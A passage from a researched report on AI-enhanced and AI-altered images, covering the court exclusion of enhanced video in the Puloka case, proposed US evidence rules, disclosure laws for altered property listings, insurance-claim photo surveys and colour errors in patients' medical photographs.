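McCullough also excluded the video under Washington's rules of evidence. Rule 702 requires expert evidence to be reliable and helpful to the jury. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. He wrote that the enhanced video "does not show with integrity what actually happened" and was made with opaque methods to represent what the model "thinks" should be shown. He feared a "time-consuming trial within a trial" about the software, in a passage quoted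 by SiliconANGLE (2024).

After the ruling, the defence could still use the original clip, and its other expert could base his testimony on it. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and the court sentenced him to life without parole in June. Topaz Labs said it "strongly" recommends against using its AI technology for forensic or legal purposes.

### Arguments for admitting enhanced footage

Courts accepted enhanced pictures long before AI. An older set of forensic guidelines, *Best Practices for Documenting Image Enhancement*, traces forensic enhancement to the 1840s and treats it as accepted practice, assuming the examiner preserves the original. Puloka's jury would also have had the original and could have compared the two versions.

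*Video's Day in Court*, a report from the Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder, contrasts Puloka with a Florida retrial a year earlier. An AI-enhanced recording played a key role in that retrial, which ended in a conviction, and nobody challenged the recording under *Frye* or *Daubert*, the corresponding test in federal courts. Some legal experts quoted in the report worry that such inconsistency makes access to justice less equal and weakens the right to present a defence. A defendant whose only footage is blurred may have no better way to support his account than to enhance it, and contesting an enhancement requires money for an expert.

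Forensic Focus' *Can AI Be Used for Forensics and Investigations?* defends the use of AI in some contexts within strict limits, pointing out that most recent advances in enhancement and tamper detection rely on it. *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section agreed with the Puloka ruling but thought courts might accept similar technology later.

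The most detailed reply is in Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels*, a guide for defence lawyers published in January 2026. Resch argues that the long history of enhancement is irrelevant because adjusting brightness or contrast and standard enlargement use the recorded data, whereas a generative model adds detail learned from other pictures. Calling the result a visual aid does not solve this, since a visual aid must still represent the original fairly. Even if jurors can compare the two versions, Resch expects them to trust the sharper one because it looks like a photograph.

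Resch also objects that the same program can give different results on different runs. A developer could partly solve this by fixing the version, settings and random numbers, but every examiner would then get the same invented details. The lack of a known error rate is a more serious problem. Resch knows of no public forensic study of how often these programs invent a face or misrepresent a hand or a weapon. To measure this, researchers could degrade clear footage of known events, enhance it, and count the errors. If a program did well on footage as poor as Puloka's, the fairness argument would be stronger. Without such a test, a judge cannot know how often the added detail is right.

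Puloka is a trial-court ruling and does not bind other courts. Resch found no appellate decision reversing it and no published US decision approving generative enhancement of video for use at trial. But published decisions are an incomplete record. In the Florida case, for example, nobody raised the question, so the judge did not rule on it.

### Proposed federal rules

The US Federal Rules of Evidence do not yet include a rule written for AI. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. It clearly covers an expert who relies on AI, but not a witness who only runs a program and brings the output to court. Proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to the same standards.

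The committee that drafts evidence rules released the proposal for public comment in August 2025. The Department of Justice argued in a letter that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules already apply, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Other commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

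In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but took no further action on it, according to its chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The new version would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. An accompanying note suggests that judges ask three questions, all of which Puloka's lawyers would have struggled to answer: whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it.

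Rule 707 would not have applied to Puloka even in federal court, since the defence called an expert. It is aimed more at someone like the Westbrook officer, who used a program without knowing what it could do. It is unclear whether the rule covers edited pictures. The Visual Evidence Lab reads the original proposal as covering AI-enhanced evidence, while Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) describes a narrower rule for AI output that amounts to an expert opinion. A sharpened photo of a number plate arguably amounts to an opinion about which letters were on the car. A brightened photo of the same plate does not look like one, although a generative editor may have redrawn the letters there too.

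The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. A party challenging an item would first have to present evidence that generative AI had fabricated it "in whole or in part". The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. At present the offering party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party says it is, and testimony from a witness who knows the scene can suffice. Furman warns in his report that such a witness may sincerely believe that a fake is real. The Westbrook department made this mistake when it defended its own photograph.

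Even this draft would be hard to use against a subtle edit. Gibberish on a label could justify an inquiry, but if an app smoothly repairs a car door in the image, the opposing party has no visible error to cite. The word "fabricated" also may not cover a real photograph that someone innocently asked an app to brighten.

Neither rule is close to adoption. Bloomberg Law calculated in May 2026 that the earliest Rule 707 could take effect was more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the two rules are needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid disagreement over burdens on litigators and how to define AI.

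### Forensic guidance

Professional guidance is more specific than the draft rules, but it also has gaps. SWGDE's documents on resizing pictures and on AI in video analysis date from 2022 and 2021 respectively, according to its own list, so both predate the editors that altered the pictures of Kirk's suspected killer and of Pretti. Resch describes the group as cautious. SWGDE warns that examiners may find it hard to identify and repeat what a machine-learning method did, and it has not adopted a standard for generative enhancement.

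SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025) helps examiners and lawyers deal with challenges to image analysis in court. SWGDE says examiners need enough training in image science to support their conclusions, a requirement that alone would have been a problem for Racherbaeumer. For particular techniques, SWGDE refers readers to its other documents.

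The broad meaning of "enhancement" adds to the difficulty. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Forensic Digital Image Processing* (2021) defines it as any process intended to improve a picture's visual appearance, which covers both adjusting the contrast and using a model to draw a new face. A lawyer who asks only whether someone "enhanced" a video will get the same answer in both cases. Resch therefore advises lawyers to demand the original file, the software version, the settings and any logs.

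### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

A case report can prove that a failure is possible. The Westbrook case showed that even a simple request to add a badge can damage a photograph. If the original is available, a case report can also show in detail what changed. It gives little information about how often failures happen, because a failure becomes a case only if someone notices it. Ten public incidents could come from 20 damaged pictures if viewers noticed half of them, or from 10,000 if they noticed one in a thousand.

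Most of the errors that viewers caught were crude. Commenters spotted gibberish on the drug packaging, and fact-checkers could point to a headless agent and an added watch. These pictures also had huge audiences, and the originals or other footage survived for comparison. Even so, a police department and a senator's staff missed the errors at first. A photo in an insurance file may have only one viewer, who has no original to compare it with and no reason to be suspicious. If an AI editor has removed a dent from a car door, that viewer will see an ordinary door.

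Resch warns in *Digital Parallel Construction* that police may use AI enhancement to generate leads without mentioning it in their reports or disclosing it to the defence. If a falsely sharpened picture leads detectives to the wrong person, the picture may never become an exhibit that anyone can challenge.

The known cases may therefore understate how common subtle erasure is and make garbled text seem more typical than it is. They also leave out the many edits that did no damage, since a newspaper has no reason to report that an officer added a badge to a photograph and nothing else changed. Estimating how often edits cause damage requires a set of pictures chosen before anyone knows which are faulty.

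## Surveys: altered property listings and insurance claims

Estate agents publish photographs in large numbers, so researchers can sample them without first knowing which ones are faulty. Coraly, which makes AI tools for agents, checked roughly 40,000 US listing photographs from the first three months of 2026, and its software flagged nearly 11% as digitally altered, according to Real Estate News' *How should MLSs, portals address AI-enhanced listing photos?* (2026). Insurance photographs are much harder to sample because they are kept in private files. Verisk, a data company that serves insurers, instead asked consumers and claims staff what they thought of editing them.

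### What Coraly's software counted

Coraly took cover images and main gallery photos from four listing websites. The share of photos flagged ranged from 8.7% on Realtor.com to 12.4% on Homes.com, with Zillow and Redfin in between. Delozier (2026), in *Most AI-altered listings go undisclosed, California law bans it*, reports an overall share of 10.8%, or about 4,300 photos.

Most of these alterations had little to do with the condition of a home, since in 69% of the altered photos somebody had replaced the sky. Without those, about 1,300 altered photos remain, or 3.3% of the sample. Real Estate News lists four typical kinds of alteration: a new sky with enhanced colours, a new sky alone, virtual staging over existing furniture, and the removal of an object. Virtual staging means drawing furniture and decoration into a photo of a room.

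The survey has no category for concealed defects. If staging software drew a sofa and also removed a stain from the wall behind it, Coraly would count the photo as staged. If an app brightened a room and filled in a crack, Coraly might count the photo as object removal or not count it at all. The 11% therefore doesn't measure how often listing photos hide damage.

Measured alteration rates were below 1% for kitchens and bathrooms, compared with 6.4% for living rooms and 5.9% for bedrooms. The kitchen and bathroom figures may be too low, because software that readily detects a new sky could easily miss a few repaired tiles. Missed edits matter in these rooms because many buyers check them for leaks and mould.

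The counts also depend on how often the detector is wrong, and automated detectors make both kinds of mistake. Suppose Coraly's caught every altered photo but also flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. If s is the true share of altered photos, then

s + 0.05 (1 − s) = 0.108

and s is about 6%. More than two-fifths of the flagged photos would be false alarms. Missed alterations would push the true figure the other way, and small repairs are probably the easiest to miss.

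Coraly ran the same kind of analysis on 217,694 pictures from 23 portals in 17 countries. Its chief executive, Fouad Bekkar, presents the results in Online Marketplaces' *Real Estate Agents Are Among The Earliest AI Adopters In Any Industry* (2026), but he gives two different totals without reconciling them. He writes that one picture in fifteen shows detectable AI enhancement, which would be about 14,500, and later refers to 23,000 altered pictures, which is more than one in ten. The likeliest explanation is that the lower figure leaves out architects' renderings of homes that developers are selling before they build them. His chart of portals excludes these renderings, which are common in Dubai. If so, about 8,500 of the 23,000 pictures never showed an existing home.

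Each portal supplied about 10,000 pictures regardless of its size, so the average of "one in fifteen" describes a typical portal better than a typical listing. The highest rate at any portal was 77 times the lowest. Across all 23 portals, virtual staging was the most common alteration, followed closely by sky replacement. Object removal was the rarest, but Bekkar considers it the most serious when the missing object is something like a pylon.

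In the US sample, more than 90% of the altered pictures had no visible disclosure on the image, in its caption, in the listing's description or in adjacent text. In the global sample, 70 of the 23,000 pictures (about 0.3%) had a visible label. The global count seems to cover only labels on the picture itself, so it may miss alterations that agents disclosed elsewhere in the listing.

Bekkar acknowledges that Coraly has a commercial interest in these findings. The company sells AI listing tools to agents and runs an index that rates portals partly on their readiness for regulation. It also worked with San Diego's listing service on a system that scans each uploaded photo, flags likely alterations and matches them to the originals. Bekkar argues that alteration is widespread and mostly legitimate, and that portals should detect and label it. Each part of that argument suits a company that sells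 both editing and detection. An independent team could test the counts by comparing a random sample of flagged and unflagged photos with the agents' originals.

### Staging software that also cleaned the walls

The property case most like the missing dent comes from Detroit, where DeAnn Wiley, an artist looking for a house to rent, noticed that landlords were staging their photos with AI and that "the AI is also cleaning up the walls, paint, windows". In person, she wrote, a house would look far more worn than its pictures. California legislators later considered her remark when they debated a bill on rental advertising, and it appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2025* (2026).

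Tangermann's *Landlords Are Using AI to Make Photos of Nasty Apartments Look Clean* describes a Detroit listing that Wiley identified. In its photos, the front of the house was comically smooth, and the rooms showed none of the grime of past decades because AI had repainted the walls or refinished the floors.

Nobody has published what the landlord asked the editor to do. If the request was only for furniture, the clean walls were off-target changes that erased real wear, which an editor that redraws the whole picture could easily make. But the landlord could just as well have asked for fresh paint. Wiley compared the listing with a Google Street View image, which shows only the outside of a house and may date from a different year. Her account is good evidence that the listing misled renters but weak evidence that the software erased the wear unasked.

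Other listings show invented features that a careful viewer can spot. In PetaPixel's *Real Estate Agents Are Using AI Images Instead of Actual Photos* (2025), a woman named Elizabeth describes pictures with stairways that led nowhere. Another person found an AI picture of a New York flat that turned a tiny sleeping loft into a much larger bedroom. An enlarged room is harder to spot than an impossible staircase because the picture can still look normal.

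Kevin Greene, a general manager at the property data company Cotality, considers subtle manipulation a bigger risk than complete fabrication. He says a tool that can brighten a photo can also remove power lines or add trees. Buyers could be misled if an agent uses such a tool to brighten a photo and it also makes changes like these.

A cabin in Cheboygan, Michigan, attracted much more anger in November 2026, though its listing hid less. The first pictures were AI images of a handsome house with two dormer windows, a flagstone path and a large deck. Later pictures were real photographs of a wrecked cabin with rubbish on the floors, plasterboard falling from the ceiling and a hole in the rear wall the size of a double doorway. The asking price was $80,800. Tangermann (2026), in *Preposterous Real Estate Listing Uses AI to Turn Dilapidated Murder Cabin*, notes that the house in the AI pictures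 would not fit on the cabin's foundation.

The seller had asked for these changes and disclosed them. The listing described the AI pictures as "concept images" for inspiration only and explained that the owner had stopped renovating because of ill health. Some Reddit users still called it fraud, and one house-hunter complained that pictures of a home's "potential" had become extremely common. Part of their complaint is that a buyer scrolling through search results would see the imaginary house first. However, anyone who opened the whole listing could see photographs of the cabin's actual condition. A renter looking at the Detroit house had no such photographs.

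A label can also be accurate but not very informative. *A Winnipeg home with a mountain view?* (Piché, 2026) reports that a listing in Winnipeg, a flat city, showed mountains behind a bungalow, with the tag "AI-generated content" in the corner of the picture. Local buyers would doubt the mountains without the tag, but they could not learn from it whether the software had also, for example, straightened the gutters.

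### The agents' case and the buyers' complaint

Agents stage photos because buyers find it hard to imagine living in empty or cluttered rooms. Jason Haber, founder of the American Real Estate Association, told Wired that a professional virtual stager might take four days and charge $500, while ChatGPT does the job in 45 seconds for free. The California Association of Realtors has pointed out another advantage to its members: a buyer cannot ask the seller to include furniture that exists only in a picture.

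Agents also have some reason not to mislead. In *AI is becoming more common in real estate photos* (Arsenych, 2026), Marco Pedri, a broker in Ontario, says that an attractive listing does not lead to a sale if the home looks different when buyers visit. The deterrent is weaker when a flaw is small enough for a visitor to overlook, or when renters commit to a home they have only seen online, as some do.

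Amrit Walia, a Toronto agent whose firm uses AI for staging, admits that it sometimes misleads people. He would allow AI to make a home look better but not different. Shion Guha, who studies data science at the University of Toronto, accepts moving furniture in a picture but not changing the size of a room. Both distinctions are sensible for changes that an agent chooses, but they are harder to apply to a stained wall. Removing the stain makes the wall look better, but if a leak caused the stain, removing it also hides an expensive fault.

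Buyers and renters complain first about wasted time. Real Estate News' *AI-modified listing photos blur line between enhancement, deception* (2026) describes how Curt Walker, a TikTok creator looking for a flat in New York, found dark, cramped rooms and a shower in the kitchen where the listing had shown a large, bright home. An agent in Minnesota took a buyer to a showing and wondered whether they had come to the right house. Frustrated buyers have started calling such photo editing "housefishing".

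Altered listing photographs do more harm to people who cannot visit the home. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports an average of 14 applicants per rental listing in Los Angeles County. With that much competition, renters may have to apply before seeing the home. Consumer Reports, which supported the California rental bill, gave the example of someone moving to the state from across the country. For that person, the photographs are the main evidence of the home's condition.

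Some agents publish altered pictures without intending to deceive anyone. According to Coraly's US study, photographers may deliver retouched files and delete the originals. An agent may also take a photo on a phone, apply a filter and upload only the result. In both cases, the best evidence of what changed is lost before the listing goes online.

### California's disclosure law

California was among the first states to regulate altered listing photos specifically. Its law, AB 723, took effect in January 2026 and covers advertisements that licensed agents, or people acting for them, place for property on sale. Agents may use an altered picture, but they must put a reasonably conspicuous statement on or next to it saying that it has been altered, and give the public access to the original through a link or QR code. On a website that the agent controls, the listing must include the original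 or a link to it.

*California AB 723* (2025) defines a picture as digitally altered if someone has used editing software or AI "to add, remove, or change elements in the image", such as walls, paint colour, flooring, utility poles and views through windows. The law exempts pictures with only common adjustments, such as lighting, sharpening and cropping, as long as these "do not change the representation of the real property".

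That last condition matters when an app makes changes the user didn't request. Suppose an agent asks an app to brighten a dim bedroom, and the app also removes a damp patch. Brightening is an exempt adjustment, but the picture shows a dry wall. On a plain reading, the exemption no longer applies, and the agent must disclose the alteration and supply the original. A lawyer could reply that the agent did not use the app "to remove" anything, but the statute contains no explicit exception for accidents.

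The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 723* (2025) analysed an earlier draft in July 2025 that exempted common adjustments if they did not change the "condition" of the property. Editing a photograph never changes the condition of a house, so a literal reader could have exempted the brightened bedroom even though its damp patch was missing from the picture. The final text refers instead to the property's representation, which directs attention to what the picture shows.

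An agent who does not notice that an app changed more than the brightness has no reason to add a label or upload the original. The criminal penalties, up to $10,000 and six months in jail, apply to wilful violations, so they probably would not cover an honest oversight.

The California Association of Realtors opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. It argued that listings spread to websites that agents don't control, that buyers expect sellers to present a home in its best light, and that the law should cover only material changes. It also noted that California already prohibited misleading property advertising. In response to a similar point about rentals, Consumer Reports later argued that the general prohibition had not stopped many landlords and that enforcement was lacking.

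A test of material change would spare agents from labelling trivial edits, but the agent would apply the test and may not have compared the edited picture with the original. If buyers can see the original, they can judge the changes themselves and look for problems such as a damp patch. This works less well if the photographer has deleted the original, or if the phone altered the scene before saving the file.

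Photographers also disagree about whether agents must disclose a replaced sky under California's AB 723. The law's definition covers adding, removing or changing elements but does not mention the sky, according to Fstoppers' *Sky Swaps in 2026*. Some photographers conclude that replacing it needs no disclosure, but a photographer named Cool disagrees because the list of examples is explicitly incomplete. Sky replacement was the most common alteration in Coraly's US sample. As of spring 2026, California's Department of Real Estate was still writing regulations for the law, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

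The California Legislature's *AB 2025* (2026) extended the approach to rentals in September 2026. It applies to anyone who advertises a rental, including a landlord without a licence, and has the same exemption for common adjustments. It also covers pictures made entirely with AI, which need a label but have no original to show.

### Rules elsewhere

Wisconsin's Act 69 will take effect at the beginning of 2027. The law requires licensed agents to disclose when technology materially alters how a marketing picture shows a property, according to Real Estate News. Because it covers only material alterations, it gives agents some of the leeway that the California Association of Realtors wanted.

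New York's rules on AI-altered listings were still only proposals in the summer of 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani wants agents in New York City to disclose AI alterations in rental listings. According to Fortune (2026), this is part of a package of 23 measures that followed testimony from more than 2,400 renters at hearings about renting in general. The Post Journal's *Limits on AI in real estate photos introduced* (2026) reports that Assemblywoman Linda Rosenthal introduced a statewide disclosure bill, A.11635. The state already prohibits misleading property advertisements, and its Department of State warned consumers about AI pictures in late 2025.

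A rental bill in the Australian state of New South Wales has a narrower disclosure requirement, which covers altered or generated pictures only if they would be "reasonably likely to mislead or deceive a person" (NSW Parliament, *Residential Tenancies Amendment (Protection of Personal Information) Bill 2025*, 2025). The penalties are A$5,500 for individuals and A$22,000 for businesses (NSW Government, *Minns Government introduces new laws to protect the personal data of renters*). The lower house had passed the bill by April 2026. Lauer expected the rules to take effect in early 2027 and gave hidden faults and distorted room sizes as examples of what they cover (*AI, privacy, and rental applications*, 2026).

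This test works better for a damp patch edited out of a photo than for a replaced sky. A landlord could brighten a photo or add a vase without labelling the photo as altered, but would have to label one that hid mould. The landlord must judge whether an alteration would mislead a stranger. California's approach is easier to follow because it mostly depends on what the software changed.

The Real Estate Council of Ontario, the provincial regulator, issued updated guidelines on AI in October 2026. Arsenych reports that agents must disclose when they use AI to stage or alter a photo, and that the council also expects them to review all AI-generated content before publishing it. A spokesperson said agents should verify the content "against physical facts".

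Of these rules, a duty to check is the most useful against changes that nobody requested. The agent can visit the home and see whether the wall is stained, which few people viewing the picture can do. A visit could also reveal an error that the phone introduced when it took the photo, which comparing the original and edited files would miss. However, an agent in a hurry will probably check the new sofa before the old wall, and a small stain is easy to forget.

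The Canadian province of Manitoba plans to ban AI images in property listings altogether. *Manitoba pledges to ban AI images in real estate* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the government promised the ban in a speech on 17 November 2026. By early December, local agents and photographers were asking for consultation because their ordinary software already has AI built in, according to Global News' *Manitoba real estate workers hope for consultation as government crafts AI ban*. Phones also have AI built in, so a ban on every picture processed with AI could exclude many ordinary photographs. A ban only on generated pictures would need a clear rule for real photos that an AI editor has redrawn.

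Industry bodies mostly favour disclosure. The National Association of Realtors, the main US trade body, requires its members to present a "true picture" of a property. In August 2026 it advised them to use AI to show what a property could look like, not to misrepresent how it looks now. Zillow supports disclosure and, when possible, making the original available beside the altered photo.

### What people would do to an insurance photo

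Verisk commissioned two US surveys between December 2025 and January 2026. One covered 1,000 adults who owned a smartphone, computer or tablet, and the other covered 300 insurance claims professionals at manager level or above. In Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026), 36% of the adults in the first survey said they were at least somewhat likely to slightly edit a photo or document to support a claim, even if this broke the insurer's rules. The figure was 55% for Generation Z, the youngest group, and 12% for baby boomers.

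Verisk (2026) reported in its press release that one in three consumers "would consider digitally altering" a claim image or document. This wording sounds more serious than the survey question, which was about a small edit. The figure also includes people who were only somewhat likely to make one. Stated willingness is also a poor measure of behaviour, because some people may not admit to bending the rules and others may never file a claim. The survey therefore does not show that a third of claim photos have been altered.

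Verisk also asked which edits were acceptable, and the answers bear more directly on beautification.

| Edit to a claim photo | Consumers who accept it |
|---|---|
| Adjusting brightness, clarity or contrast to make damage easier to see | 52% |
| Repairing a blurry or damaged photo to make damage visible | 41% |
| Cropping out unrelated background | 39% |
| Exaggerating damage | 15% |
| Creating a photo of damage that did not occur | 13% |

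The most widely accepted edit is brightening, which is what the driver in the garage wanted. An exposure slider usually does what the respondents had in mind, but a generative editor can remove the dent that the claimant hoped to show more clearly. Repairing a blurry photo is riskier still, since software that chooses the most probable picture tends to leave out a faint scratch. Of the consumers surveyed, 57% had used AI editing tools, but Verisk did not ask which tool they would use to brighten a claim photo.

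None of the options covers edits that remove damage. This is understandable in a study of fraud, because a claimant gains nothing by hiding damage, but it means the survey cannot show how often honest edits weaken a claim.

Nearly all of the professionals Verisk surveyed (99%) said they had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents, but one such document in a career would be enough for a yes. About two-thirds (66%) believed that digital media fraud often or very often escapes detection, while 58% were very confident that they could detect edits to real photos. The last two figures are opinions, and Verisk did not test anyone's ability to spot an altered picture.

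Verisk sells insurers a service that analyses claim images for signs of tampering, so it benefits if they worry about fraud. Some findings in its report, however, complicate the case for buying such a service. Among the professionals, 38% complained that detection tools miss too many fraudulent submissions and 35% that they produce too many false alarms. Just over half (53%) believed that at least half of the policyholders who alter claim photos do not realise that this may count as fraud.

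The driver who brightens a photo also risks having an honest claim flagged as suspicious, because the insurer's software may detect that AI redrew the picture even if the editor left the dent unchanged. Consumers seem aware of this risk. In the survey, 36% named having a legitimate claim denied over a wrongly flagged photo or document as a top concern, second only to higher premiums.

### Why missing damage would attract little attention

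Insurers look for damage added to photographs because it costs them money. A 2025 dispute over an Airbnb rental also involved allegedly added damage. A host in New York claimed that a guest had caused more than £12,000 of damage, and his evidence included photographs of a cracked coffee table. The guest pointed to differences between two photographs of the table and argued that someone had digitally altered them. In August, The Guardian reported that Airbnb had first told her to pay several thousand pounds, then reversed the decision, refunded her stay and apologised.

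The guest had strong reasons to examine the photographs, because she knew what condition the table was in when she left and she faced a large bill. She could also point to specific inconsistencies because there were two pictures of the same object, and a single picture would have been much harder to challenge.

When an image editor erases damage, fewer people have a reason to check whether the photo was altered. Suppose the driver's brightened photo shows an undamaged door and the insurer refuses to pay. The claims handler thinks the claim is weak and doesn't suspect the photo. The driver knows the dent exists but may blame the handler's judgement or the poor light in the garage. If the driver complains and sends a new photo, the insurer can pay the claim without anyone asking what happened to the first one. If the driver gives up, the claim stays on file as unfounded.

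When an editor erases damage from a photo, who loses depends on when the photo was taken. Erasing damage from a claim photo harms the claimant. Erasing it from a photo taken before the loss can harm the insurer. For example, a car owner buying a policy might photograph a dented door and let an app remove the dent from the picture. After a later accident, the old photo would make the dent look new, and the insurer might pay for it. A car renter faces the opposite risk. If they photograph a scratch at collection and the phone smooths it away, their photo will support the rental company when it charges them for the scratch.

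If an AI image editor removes a crack from an inspection photo of a roof, the insurer may charge too little for the policy. When the roof later leaks, the insurer may conclude that the owner caused or neglected the damage after the inspection, because the roof looks intact in the photo.

Fraud investigations are unlikely to reveal many of these errors, because investigators concentrate on claims that look too large or too well documented, and erasing damage from a photograph makes a claim look small. Detection software might flag the edited picture, but an investigator who expects added damage would find none and could close the case as a false alarm.

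Repair records offer a better way to find altered photos. Insurers could look for claims in which the workshop reported visible damage that the submitted photos did not show, then ask for the original files. Many mismatches would have ordinary causes, such as a bad camera angle or damage underneath a panel. For the rest, comparing the original with the submitted photo would show whether an editor had removed the damage.

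## Medical photographs and scans: clinical reviews and laboratory tests

A doctor who judges a rash from a patient's photograph relies on the picture much as a claims handler does, but can ask to see the patient. Nobody can check a liver scan simply by looking at the liver, but researchers can process scan data with and without AI and compare the results. The evidence about scans is therefore stronger than that about photographs.

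### Photographs that patients send to doctors

Many patients now upload a phone photo before a doctor decides whether they need an appointment. *How a lack of visual fidelity in patient-generated images risks compromising care* (Payne, Woywodt and colleagues, The Lancet Primary Care, 2026) warns that these photos can mislead the doctor. It considers the whole route from the phone's camera to the doctor's screen. Oxford University's records list it only as a journal article, and published summaries mention no trial, set of test photographs or error rate.

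In a plain-language account published by Bangor University, the team explains that phones automatically adjust exposure, balance colours, sharpen edges and compress files. Colour balancing matters most for jaundice, a yellowing of the skin and eyes that can be a sign of liver disease. A camera has to estimate the colour of the light, because a yellow lamp makes white paper look yellow. One simple method treats the average colour of any scene as grey. Suppose a close-up of jaundiced skin has average red, green and blue values of 210, 170 and 100. The method would scale all three averages to 160, removing the yellow. Phones use more sophisticated methods, but these still have to distinguish yellow light from yellow skin.

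A rash may differ from the surrounding skin mainly in its redness. Software that evens out bright and dark areas can reduce this contrast, and compressed files often store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, which blurs the edge of a faint red patch. Sharpening can exaggerate pores and hairs, but it doesn't restore the lost colour.

None of these steps requires generative AI. ICT&health's *When smartphone images misrepresent clinical truth* (2026) adds that newer filters can redraw parts of a face, soften a bruise or even out discoloured skin, sometimes without the patient knowing a filter is on. Colour changes are already harder to see on darker skin, so the same distortion may hide more from the doctor.

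Earlier research by members of Payne's team found that doctors in remote consultations sometimes missed important signs, such as jaundice or the blue tinge of low oxygen, or mistook a malignant lesion for a harmless one. Such safety incidents are relatively rare. The team now suspects that phones cause some of these mistakes, but its account describes no case where someone compared the photo with the patient and found that the phone had removed the sign. ICT&health notes that researchers still need to measure how consumer cameras affect the visibility of particular signs. Clinics often don't store video consultations, so investigators can rarely review them.

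Phone processing could plausibly mislead doctors, but no measured rate of diagnostic error supports the claim that it does. Some evidence suggests that ordinary phone photos work fairly well. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Smartphone-Based Patient-Initiated Store-and-Forward Teledermatology*, adult patients sent their own photos to dermatologists, who sorted the cases into two groups. An experienced dermatologist's classification matched the face-to-face one in 91.6% of cases, and a beginner's in 90.4%.

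Some of those matches would have happened by chance. The usual correction is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. The experienced dermatologist's κ was 0.781, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 62% of cases. The photos closed 78% of the remaining gap. The 8% to 10% of cases that didn't match could reflect phone processing, blurred pictures, the limits of any still photo or ordinary disagreement between doctors. The study included few moles and other pigmented lesions, so it gives little reassurance about melanoma.

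Payne's team advises patients to turn off filters, use daylight, add a written description and check that the photo resembles what they see. That last check can also catch errors that the camera introduced. Doctors can tell the patient what they see in the photo, and arrange an appointment if, for example, the skin looks normal to them but the patient disagrees. The team also wants phone makers to add a healthcare mode that disables filters and warns users about poor image quality. Payne and Wang (2026), in *Smartphone photos may be misleading doctors and putting patients at risk*, ask doctors whether they are assessing the real condition or an "enhanced" version.

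### How far the colours are off

Researchers have measured colour errors in clinical photographs more thoroughly than rashes missing from them. They usually express an error as ΔE, the distance between two colours on a scale designed to match human vision. *The Importance of Accurate Color in Wound Photography and Data* (James, Oropallo and colleagues, 2026) describes values above 5 as an obvious mismatch. Nurses and doctors use wound colour to tell healing tissue from dead or infected tissue.

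James and colleagues carried out a narrative review, summarising studies in words without pooling the results statistically. Their search produced 427 records. They read 90 articles in full and found only 22 with enough rigour and data to address their questions. Uncorrected photos often had large colour errors, especially in reds, yellows and blacks. In one set of conference data, the average error was 21.6, and correction against a chart of known colours reduced it to 5.8, which is still an obvious mismatch on the review's scale.

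The review also reports that a single reference colour appeared as tens of thousands of different colours across 50,900 wound photos. This count is a poor measure of the size of the errors. An ordinary image file can record about 16.7 million colours, and even a difference of one level of blue counts as a different colour.

James, one of the two people who selected the studies, founded a company that sells colour calibration. The review discloses both facts. Much of its evidence on large collections comes from conference reports. Still, its basic finding that uncorrected cameras distort colour fits with independent work on skin.

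Kang and Kim (2025), in *Region-Specific Calibration Achieves Excellent Inter-Device Reliability for Smartphone Dermatology*, compared photographs of 965 Korean people taken with a professional camera, a tablet and a smartphone. They measured the average colour of the forehead, chin, both cheeks and the area between the eyebrows. Their threshold for clinical acceptability was a colour difference (ΔE) of 2 from the professional camera's picture, and no tablet or phone picture met it before correction.

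The consumer devices recorded much weaker colour. Average redness was between 10.1 and 10.5, compared with 17.9 for the professional camera, and average yellowness was between 14.1 and 15.0, compared with 29.1. Doctors need those two colours to see a rash or jaundice. But the professional photos were taken in a room with dedicated lighting and the others in a waiting room, so the lighting may account for some or all of the difference.

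A loss of yellow can also change a skin measurement in an unexpected direction. Dermatologists use an angle calculated from lightness L and yellowness b to sort skin into six types:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

The professional camera's average lightness of 64.9 and yellowness of 29.1 give an angle of about 27°, in the "tan" group. The phone's average lightness of 60.6 and yellowness of 14.5 give an angle of about 36°, in the lighter "intermediate" group. The phone pictures were darker, but the formula gives a lighter skin group because the pictures had lost so much yellow.

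Kang and Kim then corrected the colours with a fixed formula for each device, fitted to photographs of other people in the study. They tried two versions: one formula for the whole face, and a separate formula for each region.

| | Uncorrected | One formula per device | One formula per facial region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour error, tablet | 13.27 | 3.46 | 2.23 |
| Average colour error, smartphone | 10.63 | 4.14 | 2.68 |
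| Wrong skin type, tablet | not reported | 39.2% | 19.9% |
| Wrong skin type, smartphone | not reported | 45.0% | 27.5% |

On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between devices on the skin angle rose from 0.78 with one formula to 0.93 with separate formulas. Agreement can be this high even when the phone assigns more than a quarter of people the wrong skin type, because this measure depends mostly on whether the devices rank people in the same order. Many people in the study were close to the boundary between two types, so a small error put them in the wrong one. A corrected phone photo may therefore be good enough for comparing people but not for deciding whether one person is above or below a fixed limit.

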